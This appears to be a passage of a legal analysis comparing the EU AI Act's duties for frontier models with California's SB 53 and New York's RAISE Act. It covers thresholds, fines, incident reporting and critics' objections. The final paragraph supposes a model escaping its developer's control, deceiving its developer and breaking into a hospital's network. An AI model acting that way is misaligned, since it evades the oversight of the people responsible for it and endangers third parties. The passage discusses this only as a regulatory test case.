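The Act's rules on uses may have helped its rules for general-purpose models pass. In November 2023, three of the EU's largest countries opposed binding duties for foundation models. The Parliament could insist on those duties because they were part of a larger law that the three governments also wanted. A separate bill on catastrophic risk would have faced the same opposition, with nothing else to bargain over. This explanation cannot be proven, but it is at least as plausible as the idea that the EU would otherwise have passed a stronger law for frontier models.

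#### The opposite fear

Other critics think the most advanced models get too much attention. Hacker and colleagues argue that the Code sidelines discrimination, false information and environmental damage, and they doubt that its process for identifying further risks will do much to correct this. They think the older Digital Services Act does a better job of identifying systemic risks.

Kaminski and Selbst also object that the Act requires an outside assessment for some AI that could injure people, but lets providers certify for themselves most systems that could violate fundamental rights. People affected by AI also get few rights. Under the GDPR, someone can complain to a data protection authority and sue either the authority or the company, which is how many privacy questions reach the EU's Court of Justice. The AI Act gives no such right to sue. A rejected job applicant can ask for an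 explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system, but otherwise has to rely mainly on other laws.

The EU's Product Liability Directive does not make up for this. It covers injuries and property damage but does not compensate people for discrimination alone, so it would not help the applicant. Kaminski and Selbst are not quite right to say that the EU has no harmonised product liability law, though the Commission did withdraw a proposed AI liability directive in 2025.

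Most of these weaknesses come from the product-safety approach of the 2021 proposal, and the model chapter caused none of them. Late standards and a campaign to cut regulation, not the model rules, delayed the high-risk duties. The critics have a stronger case about the Code, because its drafters did have to choose which risks to prioritise.

Competition for resources looks more likely now than it did during the negotiations. Originally, national authorities were going to supervise most AI systems and the Commission was going to supervise models, each with its own staff. The Omnibus has since made the Commission's AI Office responsible for many systems too. If the Office's budget doesn't grow, the same technical experts could have to handle both complaints about recruitment tools and warnings about dangerous models. Oversight of either systems or models could suffer, depending on which cases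 the Office puts first.

### Two American laws that start from the developer

California and New York have passed AI laws without use tiers. Both laws put their main duties on large developers of the most powerful models, regardless of how customers use those models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final text closely follows California's, applies from January 2027.

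| | EU rules for models with systemic risk | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Harm in question | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Much the same as California |
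| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

#### What the state laws reach

SB 53 covers a company once it begins training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, whether or not it ever sells the model. The long European argument about "placing on the market" therefore does not arise. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and regularly send the state a summary.

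California also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, apart from sensitive details, and to follow them. Under the EU's Code, a provider has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

#### What the EU Act reaches

The EU Act imposes a legal duty to reduce systemic risks, while SB 53 mostly requires a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risks and then do what it described. The Commission can also demand access to a model for testing, order changes and take the model off the market. California's attorney general can seek a fine but has none of these powers under SB 53. A company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that would have the full duties in California, could be fined up to €15 million in the EU, many times the state's maximum for a single violation.

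The EU rules also cover more models and more kinds of harm. Their compute threshold is ten times lower, they set no minimum revenue, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. A model that discriminated against millions of people without killing anyone would not pose a catastrophic risk under California's law. It might pose a systemic risk under the EU Act, though the definition makes this hard to show. Unlike the two state laws, the EU Act also entitles the Lyon firm to information about the model it builds on, and it regulates the firm's screener.

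#### What none of them has

Neither state requires approval before release, sets a numerical limit on risk or lets officials stop a training run. Since neither law started from a list of uses, this is good evidence that a law can lack these powers for reasons other than a use-based design.

New York came closest to adopting a stricter law. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law, negotiated with the governor, omits the ban. In Brussels, governments also removed the strictest rules late in the process, including mandatory outside testing. Industry lobbied against strict rules in both places, which may explain their removal better than the legal design does.

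The comparison supports one part of the argument about the EU, because California shows that a law can plainly cover internal use if it is built around the developer rather than the market. But the state defines a reportable incident narrowly. A model's escape from its developer's control usually counts only if someone dies or is injured, with an exception for some cases in which the model deceives its developer. If the Californian developer's unreleased model broke into a hospital's network without hurting anyone, SB 53 would cover the model but might not require a report of the break-in. Under the EU Act, the break-in would probably be serious enough to report, but the developer could dispute whether the Act covered the model.
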